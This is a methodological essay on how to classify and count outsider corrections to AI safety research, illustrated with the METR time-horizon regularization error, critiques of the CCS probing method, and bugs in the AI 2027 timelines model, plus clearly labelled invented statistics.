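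An invented example shows why that changes the horizon. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of tasks that take a person 4 hours, and the curve must pass through that point. With β = 1, the 50% horizon is 9.3 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.8, the curve falls more slowly from 70% to 50%, so the 50% horizon rises to 11.5 hours. The 80% horizon falls from 2.3 hours to 2.0. Removing the penalty would cut this model's 50% estimate by 19%.

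For a weak model that fails at most tasks, flattening the curve lowers the 50% horizon instead. METR found both effects in its real data. Fixing the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models. According to The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in an interview that the penalty had mattered little while data was plentiful but distorted the estimates as models approached the limit of the task suite.

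METR called this a mistake, so its status is accepted. Its severity is debatable, but level 3 fits better than level 2 because the horizons are the main results on METR's page and several of them shrank. The argument for level 2 is that a 20% change is small next to the horizons' confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions.

### Looking for whoever found it

Working backward from the fix gives the following timeline.

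| Date | What happened | What it reveals about the finder |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | METR releases a larger task suite and updates its public data | Outsiders could refit the curves before the fix |
| 20 February 2026 | METR adds Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to modelling choices |
| 3 March 2026 | METR corrects the mistake and adds a line to its update log | METR names nobody |
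| 20 March 2026 | METR publishes an explanation with the formula | METR names nobody |
| Spring 2026 | Barnes discusses "the specific mistake we made" | She doesn't mention who found it |

The log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has 17 entries from March 2025 to 8 May 2026, nearly all of them about new models. Only the entry for 3 March reports a mistake, and it reads in full: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." This disclosed the correction, but readers had to wait 17 days for the details. The page went live on 6 February, so a coder who wants to see the uncorrected estimates there needs a copy saved between then and 3 March.

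The data and code were public, so the finder didn't need access to METR's private material. METR (2026) announced in January that the new suite had 34% more tasks than the old one, and anyone could refit the curves to the updated results. About 85% of the tasks are private, but the mistake was in the calculation METR applied to the scores, so people could notice it without seeing the tasks. If finding it had required private files, that would have been a reason to think an insider found it.

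METR fixed the mistake 11 days after it added Opus 4.6. Perhaps someone at METR thought the new estimate looked odd and checked the code, or perhaps a reader did. The dates fit both explanations equally well.

Public complaints from before the fix don't establish who found the error either. In December 2025, a forum user pointed out that one of METR's curves ran below the model's actual success rates on tasks of half an hour to two hours. An overly flat curve could produce that gap, but the user attributed it to the model's failures on longer tasks and didn't mention a penalty, so this is grade C evidence at most. The backlinks to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* include a comment from 1 March 2026, two days before the fix, but its date matters only if the comment identifies the penalty.

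Crediting the person who explained the error would also be a mistake. METR names Alexander Barry as the author of the 20 March note, but in it he refers to "finding one clear mistake in the time horizon model" without saying who found it. Even if Barry did, he would be hard to classify. Korenblit, an undergraduate who refitted METR's data, mentions a forum comment by Barry. It appears to be one whose writer described himself as a statistician who does some work with METR, which would put Barry somewhere between a team member and an outsider.

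The analysis code's history on GitHub could provide better evidence. METR made the penalty too weak to have any practical effect by raising C from 10 to 100,000, so the coder should look for a changed number, not a deleted line. A commit message thanking someone for noticing the problem would make this a grade A case. An issue that identified the penalty before 3 March would make it grade B.

We can't tell from METR's log, its explanation or Barnes's interview who found the error, so on this evidence the case is grade D. The correction still belongs in the dataset, but it would be arbitrary to count it as an insider correction because METR announced the fix, or as an outsider correction because readers had been criticising the curves.

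### Private reports and shared credit

The simplest way to resolve a case like this is to ask. The coder can email the authors and anyone who may have reported the error, and put the same questions to each of them separately:

- How did you first learn of the error, and when?
- Did anyone outside the team mention it before then?
- Is there a dated message, commit or note that shows this?
- May the study publish your answer?

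A private email can identify the finder as clearly as a printed acknowledgement, but readers can't check it. The coder should mark these cases as grade A by private confirmation, and the investigator should calculate the outsiders' share with and without them. The coder should also record when only one side replies, because authors who are happy to share the credit may be more likely to answer than authors who would rather not discuss the mistake.

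Private reports can stay hidden for a long time. Chandna and colleagues, for instance, wrote to the RLHF paper's authors about a year before publishing their critique. If the authors had quietly changed their code and the critics had never published, the change would have looked like the authors' own discovery. Critics who contact the authors first, which many people consider polite, are therefore more likely to lose credit in the dataset than critics who post immediately.

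Sometimes two people or groups find the same error independently, as with the two groups who showed that the best-of-n formula was only a bound. If their reports have different dates, the coder records whoever reported the error first as the finder and the other as an independent rediscoverer. A private email counts as a dated report if someone can produce it. If the order is unclear, the coder should list both. The outsider share is unaffected if both are outsiders, but if one is an insider, the investigator should calculate the share twice, once with each as the finder.

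The most common conflict will probably arise when an author replies to a critic, "Thanks, we had already noticed this." That may well be true, since teams often know about problems before they fix them, but it is also an easy way to avoid embarrassment. A dated commit or internal message from before the critic's report is good evidence for the author's claim. Without one, the coder should enter both names and note the disagreement.

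The person who announces a correction may also not be the one who found the error. A student may spot a bug and let a supervisor write the post, or a journalist may report a complaint that first appeared in a GitHub issue. The dataset should have separate columns for who found the error, who reported it to the authors, who fixed it and who announced the correction. For METR's correction, only the finder and the reporter are unknown.

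An AI model may be the first to flag a faulty line. In that case, the finder column should credit the person who ran the program and confirmed the result, and a separate column should name the program. Aquarius and colleagues' work is a good precedent. They found many of the duplicated images with Imagetwin, caught some that it missed by eye, and reviewed every suspicious article before calling it problematic.

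## Deciding who counts as an outsider

A study of AI safety research could define "outsider" in at least four ways, depending on what the person has to be outside of. Knowing who found an error is therefore not enough to tell whether that person was an outsider.

If an outsider is anyone whose name isn't on the paper, a colleague who works down the corridor from the lead author counts as one. If an outsider must come from another organisation, that colleague is an insider. If outsiders are people who work outside the leading AI companies, an OpenAI researcher who corrects an Anthropic paper is an insider, even though the two companies compete. Defining outsiders as people outside the AI safety community would leave few of them, since most people who read safety papers closely enough to find mistakes probably work on safety themselves.

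In *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science*, the philosopher De Canson (2025) draws the line further out, separating institutional science, which professionals do as part of their jobs, from lay science, which is everything else. Her examples of lay science include groups of people with HIV or long COVID who criticised the design of clinical trials and the theories behind them. Data support a conclusion only with the help of background assumptions, and she argues that these groups were well placed to notice bad ones. By the same reasoning, AI safety researchers at different organisations may overlook the same error because they share the assumption behind it.

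The outsider share measures how many corrections come from people without ties to the original team, so an outsider can only be defined as someone outside the team or outside its organisation. Working at a leading AI company, or in AI safety at all, does not by itself tie the finder to that team. Both facts are worth recording, because many readers will want to know how much correction comes from outside the industry. But if an investigator used them to define outsiders, a company researcher would count as an insider on a university paper they had nothing to do with. The organisation is the better boundary for the main figure, because colleagues can often see unpublished work and may have reasons to protect it.

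### A university method and its critics at Google

An exchange from 2022 and 2023 shows how much the choice of boundary matters. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find out what a language model represents as true, even when its output is false. Three of the paper's four authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and the fourth was at Peking University.

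Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers run both versions through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then train a probe, a small function that turns the activations into a probability that each version is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The training uses no correct answers. It only looks for the probe with the lowest value of

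loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The part in square brackets is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The rest penalises a probe that avoids committing itself by answering 0.5 every time. Across five models and ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. Burns and colleagues justified the method by saying that truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

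A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) refuted that justification. Five of its six authors worked at Google DeepMind and the sixth at Google Research. In the main proof, a probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with some arbitrary property, such as containing an even number of letters, and the reverse for all other questions. Both parts of the loss are then zero, the lowest possible value, although the probe has nothing to do with truth.

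The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance (50%), and in many training runs CCS sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion and ignored the review. In a subtler version, Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while still doing well on other topics.

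Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the film-review experiment may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. They may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer. Either way, the probes had learned something other than the truth about the review. The original paper's accuracy figures still stand, but its explanation for them is wrong. Under the definitions used here, this error is an overstated conclusion, which only the broad definition includes.

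The critics also corrected what they call an unmotivated downward bias in the loss. If a probe gives both answers the same probability p, it has no preference between them, so p should be 0.5. But the loss is then (2p − 1)² + p², which is lowest at p = 0.4. This correction needs its own row in the dataset because fixing the formula would leave the wrong explanation in place.

Other people had criticised CCS before Google's researchers did. Farquhar and colleagues list five earlier critiques, which makes it harder to say who found what:

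| Date | Critic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Huben | Suggested that a model might contain many truth-like features |
| March 2023 | Roger | Built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy |
| May 2023 | Emmons | Noticed that a simpler method did almost as well as CCS |
| July 2023 | Levinstein and Herrmann | Found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency cannot guarantee finding it |
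| November 2023 | Fry and colleagues | Raised accuracy with probes whose outputs clustered around 0.5, which casts doubt on reading them as probabilities |
| December 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues | Proved that arbitrary features fit the loss, and showed which ones CCS learns |

Huben's suggestion was a hypothesis, so it doesn't meet the test for a correction. Levinstein and Herrmann had an argument and evidence against the same justification five months before Farquhar and colleagues at Google proved it wrong. A strict coder would credit Levinstein and Herrmann with finding the error and record Farquhar and colleagues as having settled the matter. A coder who thinks the proof exposed a deeper error could defend giving it a separate row.

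Burns and colleagues had reported that a standard statistical technique, which ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most, averaged 70.1% accuracy. Emmons pointed out that the consistency loss could therefore account for little of their method's accuracy. Google's researchers had no employer in common with the four original authors, but three of the four were at Berkeley, where Emmons was then a doctoral student.

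### Three kinds of tie

The coder should record affiliation, access and prior collaboration separately, because a single "outsider" column can't hold all three. The table lists proposed criteria for what counts as a tie in the main figures. The coder should also record weaker connections, so that others can recalculate the share with a stricter definition of an outsider.

| Measure | Counts as a tie | Recorded but not counted |
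|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Staff, students and fellows of an organisation on the paper; contractors and grantees it pays; staff who left within the past five years | Another research group at the same university; a funder that both sides share |
| Access | Non-public material from the original team that the finding depended on | Private material from anywhere else |
| Prior collaboration | A joint paper in the past five years; the same doctoral supervisor | Thanks in an earlier paper; contact about the critique itself |

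The coder should judge every tie as it stood when the finder identified the error. A company may later hire someone because they found a mistake in its work, but that person was still an outsider when they found it. Ties may also change before a critique is published. According to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, the work began during Lukas Fluri's internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2024, but the critique appeared in December 2025. A coder who looked up his employer on that date could miss his tie to the center.

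The organisations printed on the paper are the best guide to who counts as part of the original team. If the coder also included every employer an author has joined since, one author's move to Google would make thousands of Google staff insiders.

### Affiliation

Affiliation is the easiest tie to establish, because papers, staff pages and forum profiles usually show where someone works. Sorting people by affiliation also allows the closest comparison with the browser studies, which separated people at Google and Mozilla from everyone else.

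People with partial ties to the organisation are the hardest to classify. Former staff count as insiders for five years because they still know the code and the people. That limit is arbitrary, so the investigator should check whether two years or ten would change the result. Contractors can be hard to spot because their names may not appear on the organisation's website. METR's critics include someone who helped to build one of its task collections and a statistician who does some work with it. If METR paid them, both count as insiders by affiliation, although they may have had no say in the paper.

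A grant counts as a tie if the company being criticized funds the critic, because the critic then has something to lose by embarrassing it. Sharing a funder does not count, because two researchers with the same funder may never have met. Burns, for example, held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has supported a great deal of AI safety research. Counting shared funders as ties would classify many unconnected people as insiders.

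Universities and companies also need different treatment. A company can control what its staff publish and can let them read each other's code, so it makes sense to treat the whole company, including its subsidiaries and separate laboratories, as one organisation. Somebody at Google Research who corrects a Google DeepMind paper is therefore an insider. A university has much less control over its research groups, which often know little about each other's unpublished work. Two people at a university should count as tied if they belong to the same group or research centre.

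The coder should ignore whether the person who found the error was working at the time. An Anthropic engineer who finds a bug in an Anthropic paper on a day off has the same colleagues and knowledge as on a workday. De Canson's definition of lay science includes work that professional scientists do outside their jobs, which is a sensible way to describe the activity but not to decide who is an outsider.

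### Access

The access measure has four levels: the paper alone, public code and data, public model weights, and non-public material. The coder should record the lowest level needed to find the error, along with any other access the finder had.

The critiques of CCS show why the lowest level is more informative. Emmons needed only the paper, since he compared two averages that Burns and colleagues had reported. The proof by Farquhar and colleagues also needed only the paper, because it follows from the formula for the loss. Their experiments required the activations of a working model. Some used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that the public cannot download, but they often got similar results with T5, whose weights are public. Someone without a job at Google could therefore have made much the same discovery.

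Chinchilla also shows why it matters whose private material the finder used. The researchers had privileged access to their own employer's model, but that access gave them no private information about the team at Berkeley. Counting them as insiders would confuse having good resources with being connected to that team.

Black-box access to a model lets testers send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect or change the model's internals. Companies sell black-box access to many of their models. That is enough to discover that a published refusal rate is wrong, but not to train a CCS probe, which reads the model's activations. The coder can put a model that anyone may query in the same category as public code and data, and note that its weights are closed.

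Neither term covers training data, internal documents or records of failed experiments. A government tester might have only black-box access to a model but also see the company's own test results, which count as non-public material. The coder should therefore describe what the finder saw rather than rely on the label.

Authors sometimes give critics extra material. The public code for the paper on misleading answers lacked an early stage of training, so Chandna and colleagues rebuilt that stage from a description the authors gave them. But both problems they reported could be found from the public code alone, so both findings belong under public code, with a note about the authors' help.

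### Prior collaboration

Classifying people by affiliation would count someone at another university as an outsider even if they had written five papers with the person they are correcting. That history could make them more likely to notice an error, because they know how the team works, or less willing to publish it.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the best-known study to define outsiders by collaboration. It examined what happened to 3,076 small areas of biomedical research after 452 eminent scientists died while still active, and compared them with 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive. A collaborator was anyone who had ever written a paper with the scientist before the death. The researchers counted a new article as collaborators' work if at least one of its authors was an identifiable collaborator,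 and as outsiders' work otherwise.

After a leading scientist died, articles by collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison areas, while articles by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. The increase was largest among influential work. The published coefficients imply that non-collaborators produced about 38% more articles in the top 1% by citations. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading scientist who is still alive. They found little sign that the scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out, so the prospect of a confrontation may have been enough to deter outsiders.

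These were new research articles, and presumably few were corrections. But if outsiders avoid contradicting famous people in general, that reluctance may partly explain a low outsider share of corrections to papers by famous authors.

The study also has a gap that an AI safety investigator should avoid copying. The researchers could identify authors only if they were on the faculty of an American medical school or had funding from the National Institutes of Health, so they could not systematically identify scientists at companies or foreign universities. An article whose only collaborator worked at a drug company would have counted as the work of outsiders. This did limited harm to their comparison, because the same error occurred in both sets of research areas. An outsider share has no comparison group to offset the error, so every tie the coder fails to find raises the share.

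Even within this project, "outsider" had more than one meaning. In an earlier version with the same title, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) reported that the additional articles were more likely to come from scientists who had not been active in the field before. Such newcomers may come from another discipline, whereas a non-collaborator may be a direct rival who has worked on the same problem for decades. An AI safety study can distinguish the two by recording whether the person who found the error had published on the topic before.

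### What replication studies show about ties

Research on replication suggests that researchers' ties to the original team affect what they report. In *Replications in Psychology Research*, Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) read 500 randomly chosen psychology articles that used the word "replication". Of these, 68% reported an actual replication. Replications were significantly less likely to succeed when the new team shared no authors with the original team.

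Makel and Plucker later did the same for education research. The American Educational Research Association's announcement, *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014), gives the success rates.

| Who repeated the study | Successful replications |
|---|---|
| The original authors, in the same publication | 88.7% |
| A team with at least one original author, in a new publication | 70.6% |
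| An entirely new team | 54% |

A coder who recorded only whether the authors overlapped would merge the top two rows and lose the largest difference in the table, 18 percentage points. The gap between partly overlapping and entirely new teams is slightly smaller. Authors who can't repeat their own result before publication may leave it out of the paper, so the top row probably reflects what gets published as much as who did the work.

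The rates don't show which teams were right. New teams may have exposed false results, or they may have lacked the skill to repeat a difficult procedure. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (Laws, 2016) quotes an old warning that researchers who repeat their own work are influenced by what they have already done, and those who repeat someone else's may want to prove that person wrong. Outsiders will therefore supply more than their share of failed replications. This affects the outsider share only under the broad definition, because the strict one leaves failed replications out.

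The psychology figures come from searching databases for words such as "replication". *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging*, which re-examined that work, reports that such searches miss over 80% of the articles whose authors say they replicated something. If insiders and outsiders describe their replications differently, the search could distort the comparison between them.

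Another review, *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, examined contact between teams as well as shared authorship in 177 replication studies, mostly in psychology and health. In 16 of them (9.0%), the original and replicating teams had an author in common. In another 44 (24.9%), the replicating team reported contact with the original authors. The remaining 117 (66.1%) had no shared author and reported no contact. Outsiders therefore conducted 91% of these studies if only shared authorship counts as a tie, and 66% if contact counts too.

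Contact with the original authors is a poor basis for counting a critic as tied to them, because responsible critics usually write to them before publishing. Farquhar and colleagues thank Burns for discussing their work and commenting on drafts. Counting this as a tie would penalise them for being careful. Burns's comments also don't mean that Burns accepted the criticism, so the coder would need a public statement before recording it as accepted.

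Acknowledgements in papers written before the error was found are better evidence of a relationship, but still weak. Burns and colleagues thank Jared Kaplan of Anthropic for early suggestions and resources, which is real help, and several other people for feedback. They also thank Paul Christiano, as do Farquhar and colleagues. The field is so small that a rule treating a shared acquaintance as a relationship would leave almost no outsiders.

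### Coding real cases

The next table applies the three measures to corrections already mentioned. The original paper on misleading answers had nine authors. Two of them, Ruiqi Zhong and Jacob Steinhardt, were at Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI is based. Steinhardt also co-wrote the CCS paper.

| Correction | Finder | Affiliation | Lowest access needed | Prior collaboration | At a leading AI company |
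|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF models and reward models lacked the story | Chandna, Fluri and Carroll | Outside, but same university as two authors | Public code | Still to check | No |
| Arbitrary features satisfy the CCS loss | Farquhar and colleagues, if the proof gets its own row | Outside | Paper alone | Still to check | Yes |
| The consistency loss adds little to CCS | Emmons | Outside, but same university as three authors | Paper alone | Still to check | No |
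| METR's regularization mistake | Unknown | Unknown | Public code and data | Unknown | Unknown |

The entries for the two Berkeley critics are based on the assumption that they belonged to different research groups from the authors they corrected. Before recording "outside", the coder should check whether Zhong or Steinhardt had a post at the centre where the critique began, and whether Emmons had one in the group that developed CCS.

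All three known finders are outsiders under the proposed rule. A study that counted sharing a university as a tie would treat only Google's researchers as outsiders, while a study of corrections from outside the leading companies would count everyone except them. Both studies could report their results as "corrections by outsiders" despite having no cases in common.

METR's mistake shows that the coder can sometimes record the finder's access without knowing who the finder was. But the fact that the data and code were public doesn't prove the finder was an outsider, since METR's own staff could have used the same files.

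The measures can also give different shares for a whole dataset. In the first section's invented example, outsiders by affiliation found 18 of 30 corrections, and 6 of those 18 came from people who had once written a paper with the team. Suppose that the authors found the other 12, and that 3 of the 18 relied on non-public material, including one from a past co-author.

| Rule for counting a finder as an outsider (all numbers invented) | Corrections | Outsider share |
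|---|---|---|
| No tie by affiliation | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| No use of non-public material | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| No prior collaboration | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| None of the three ties | 10 of 30 | 33% |

Which figure to emphasise depends on the purpose. The figure based on access is useful for deciding whether a company should release its code, and the one based on prior collaboration is useful for checking whether critics are too close to the authors. Affiliation is the most practical headline figure because it has the fewest missing values.

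### Mixed teams

A critique may have several authors, only some of whom have ties to the original team. If the evidence shows which of them noticed the error, the coder should classify that person. For example, a blog post may say that a student found the bug and two colleagues helped confirm it.

When nobody says which member of a group noticed the error, the simplest rule is the one Azoulay and colleagues used, under which a single tie makes the whole group insiders. This avoids exaggerating the role of outsiders, but it makes larger groups more likely to count as insiders. Checking the paper on misleading answers for past collaboration means comparing 3 critics with 9 authors, which makes 27 pairs. If each pair had a 1% chance of having written a paper together, independently of the others, the chance of at least one tie would be 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, compared with 1% for one critic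 and one author.

The investigator should therefore flag mixed groups and recalculate the share with all of them counted as outsiders. Splitting the credit, so that a group of three outsiders and one insider adds three-quarters of a correction to the outsiders' total, is less precise than it looks. It assumes that each member was equally likely to have spotted the error, but often a single person found it.

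If an original author is one of the critics, the coder should record the correction as coming from an insider, unless there is evidence that someone else noticed the problem first and then invited the author to help.

### Pseudonymous finders

Forum users and PubPeer commenters often don't give their real names, and some may be insiders. Although insiders could fix the paper themselves, a junior employee who thinks a manager's result is wrong has a good reason to use a pseudonym instead. Counting all unidentified people as outsiders would also repeat a problem in the study of scientists' deaths, where collaborators the researchers couldn't identify were put in the wrong group.

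A coder may still be able to fill in some columns for a critic who uses a pseudonym. If the account has a long history, its posts may mention an employer or link to a paper, and the critique usually shows what material the critic used. If the critique quotes a line from a public repository, the coder can enter "public code" under access and "unknown" under affiliation and prior collaboration.

The coder can also privately message the account to ask whether its owner has ever worked for or written with the original team. The owner can answer yes or no without giving a name, and the coder should mark the answer as unverified. Coders shouldn't try to identify anyone by comparing writing styles or searching for leaked details. Being exposed could get the person fired, and one more unclassified case would do the study little harm.

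The main calculation for that measure should exclude corrections when the correctors' ties remain unknown, and the results should include the number excluded. A second calculation can show how much the share would change if all of these correctors were outsiders, or if all were insiders.

### Errors that an AI system found

As AI systems get better at finding errors, more critiques will start with someone asking a model what is wrong with a paper. The person who ran the model counts as the finder, so that person's ties decide the classification. For example, if a checker finds an error in a paper's code, the correction is an insider's if the authors ran the checker and an outsider's if a stranger did.

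The company that built the model doesn't affect the classification. For example, one reader used Fable 5 to search the code behind the paper on misleading answers. Anthropic makes Fable 5, and some of the paper's authors worked there. If the reader confirmed one of the possible bugs, the reader would still count as the finder, because Anthropic had no part in choosing the paper or checking the output.

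When one person posts a model's raw output and another confirms that a bug listed in it is real, the coder should enter both, since each did part of the work, and apply the rule for mixed teams. When an automated agent posts a finding from an account with no named operator, the coder should try to find out who started the agent. If that fails, the coder should treat the account as pseudonymous.

Readers can use the column that names the AI system to recalculate the share without AI-assisted findings, which is useful when many of the corrections came from one person's automated sweep.

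## Computing the share and its uncertainty

In an invented example, a study searched 200 works and documented 80 corrections. Outsiders, meaning people without a tie by affiliation, found 38 of them, and insiders found 30. The coders could not establish who found the other 12. Among corrections with a known finder, the outsider share is 38/68, or 56%.

### Chance and unknown finders

If the 200 works are a random sample from a longer list, a different sample would have given a somewhat different share. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. If investigators repeated the study many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the share for the whole list. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a percentage:

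[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of corrections with known finders, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 38/68 and n = 68, the interval runs from about 44% to 67%.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which works almost as well here but fails for small groups. For example, if outsiders found none of the 5 corrections to forum posts, the simpler interval would run from 0% to 0%, implying that outsiders never correct forum posts. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 43%.

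The outsider share is 38/80, or 47.5%, if the 12 unknown finders were all insiders, and 50/80, or 62.5%, if they were all outsiders. The true share for these 80 corrections lies between those bounds, provided the coders classified everyone else correctly.

The bounds, which are slightly narrower than the Wilson interval, measure uncertainty from missing information on corrections already in the dataset, while the Wilson interval measures uncertainty from which works the study happened to sample. A study ten times as large, with the same proportions, would narrow the Wilson interval to 52–60% and leave the bounds unchanged. Identifying the 12 finders would remove the bounds, but the Wilson interval would still be about 21 points wide instead of 23.

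The bounds also don't show that the middle of the range is more likely than the ends. Reporting 56% assumes that outsiders found about 7 of the 12. That is probably too many, because an insider's discovery often leaves no public trace. If outsiders found only 3 of the 12, the share is 41/80, or 51%.

To allow for both the unknowns and sampling error, an investigator can take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 38/80 and the upper end of the interval for 50/80, which gives 37% to 72%. This range is cautious because it combines the worst case for the unknowns with an unlucky sample.

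### Several corrections to one paper

The Wilson formula treats each correction as a separate piece of evidence, like one toss of a coin. Corrections to the same paper seldom are. A critic who has gone to the trouble of running a team's code may find four bugs in it, and an author who discovers one wrong table will probably recheck the others. Suppose the 68 corrections with known finders are distributed like this:

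| Papers | Corrections to each | Who found them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Outsiders |
| 4 | 4 | Outsiders |
| 3 | 4 | Insiders |
| 12 | 1 | Outsiders |
| 18 | 1 | Insiders |

Eight papers account for more than half of the corrections. Without the paper that has ten corrections, the outsider share would be 28/58, or 48%, so outsiders may have a majority only because of one energetic critic.

Resampling whole papers takes this into account. Statisticians call the method a cluster bootstrap, and it needs only a short program:

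1. Draw 200 works at random from the 200 that the study searched, putting each one back before the next draw. Some works will come up two or three times and others not at all.
2. Include every correction to each work drawn. If a work comes up twice, count its corrections twice.
3. Calculate the outsider share.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

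For this dataset, the range is roughly 32% to 75%, nearly twice as wide as the Wilson interval. The paper with ten corrections is missing from about 37% of the resamples and appears more than once in about 26%, which is why the share varies so much. The resampling has to include works without corrections, because the number of corrections would also vary if someone repeated the study.

Resampling papers doesn't account for one person having corrected many different papers. The investigator can check how much this matters by leaving out each person's corrections in turn to see how much the share changes. If the study took separate samples of company papers, university papers and forum posts, the program should also resample within each group to match how the study chose its works.

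### A grid of definitions

None of these ranges reflects the decisions about what to count. The investigator can show their effect by recalculating the share under every combination of definitions. In the grid below, the loose definition of an outsider includes anyone who didn't write the paper, even the authors' colleagues. The main definition excludes people with a tie by affiliation, and the strict one also excludes people with a tie through access or past collaboration. The columns use the strict and broad definitions of a correction, each with and without corrections that the authors have disputed or not answered. For simplicity, the grid assumes that the coders know every finder's ties and that authors accepted every correction an insider found.

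| Definition of outsider (all numbers invented) | All corrections, broad | All corrections, strict | Accepted only, broad | Accepted only, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: not an author | 45/68 (66%) | 26/42 (62%) | 27/50 (54%) | 20/36 (56%) |
| Main: no tie by affiliation | 38/68 (56%) | 21/42 (50%) | 20/50 (40%) | 15/36 (42%) |
| Strict: no tie of any kind | 26/68 (38%) | 14/42 (33%) | 13/50 (26%) | 10/36 (28%) |

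The share runs from 26% to 66% across the twelve cells. Outsiders find most errors in five of them, four of which use the loose definition. Reporting only "56%, with an interval of 44% to 67%" would hide this variation.

The grid also shows which decisions affect the share most. Moving from the loose to the strict definition of an outsider lowers it by 28 or 29 points. Counting only accepted corrections lowers it by up to 16 points. Among accepted corrections, choosing between the strict and broad definitions of a correction changes the share by only 2 points, so that choice isn't worth arguing about.

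The investigator should choose the main cell before seeing any results, but still publish the whole grid. Averaging the cells would be a mistake, because they measure different things and there is no reason to think they are equally good. Each cell also has its own sampling error. For example, the 95% Wilson interval for 10/36 runs from 16% to 44%, and resampling papers would probably widen it.

### Weighting by consequence

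So far, a wrong number in an appendix has counted as much as an error that reverses a paper's conclusion. A weighted share gives serious corrections more influence:

weighted outsider share = total weight of outsiders' corrections ÷ total weight of all corrections with a known finder

The severity scale is the obvious source of weights, but it only puts corrections in order. It doesn't say how many local errors equal one reversed conclusion, so the investigator has to choose. Here are two choices for the same 68 corrections:

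| Severity (all numbers invented) | By outsiders | By insiders | Gentle weight | Steep weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: Local error | 14 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 3: Weakened conclusion | 15 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 4: Unsupported conclusion | 7 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 5: Reversed conclusion | 2 | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| **Outsider share** | | | **62%** | **68%** |

Both weighted shares are higher than 56% because outsiders found more of the serious errors in this example. That could easily happen in a real study, since people seldom publish critiques of trivial errors.

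Steep weights make the result depend on very few cases. Insiders made one correction that reversed a conclusion, and if the coders had attributed it to an outsider, the steeply weighted share would rise from 68% to 78%. A common measure of this dependence is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With the steep weights, this is about 20, so the 68 corrections provide roughly as much information as 20 equally weighted ones. The weighted share therefore works better as a secondary result than as the headline.

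When the consequence of a correction has been measured, that measurement is better than a severity level. One widely read forecast reports such a measurement for its own corrections.

### Two paid critics of the AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 is a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The group published it in April 2025 with a model forecasting when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend. The group invited criticism and offered to pay for it.

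Two outsiders, Peter Johnson and a computational physicist who writes as titotal, received $500 each. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing all the problems they raised, plus a few small ones the authors noticed, moved the median arrival date of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. That median comes from the time-horizon version of the model, with inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the authors. The model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

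Fixing one bug that titotal had exposed would by itself have moved the median nine months later. The model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, from 1.1 times the normal pace at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant the part above 1 to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5. The code instead applied constant percentage growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway through, research should have been running at

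1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 times the normal pace

but the code had it running at

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 times the normal pace

so the superhuman coder arrived too soon.

Titotal found the bug by running the model backwards. For 2022, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down. Another of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped research up by 3–30%. Titotal concluded that the equation was bad, while the authors said that they had coded it wrongly. The original code supports the authors' account, because it stored these inputs with the 1 already subtracted. Either way, the finding meets the strict definition of a correction, and titotal is the finder.

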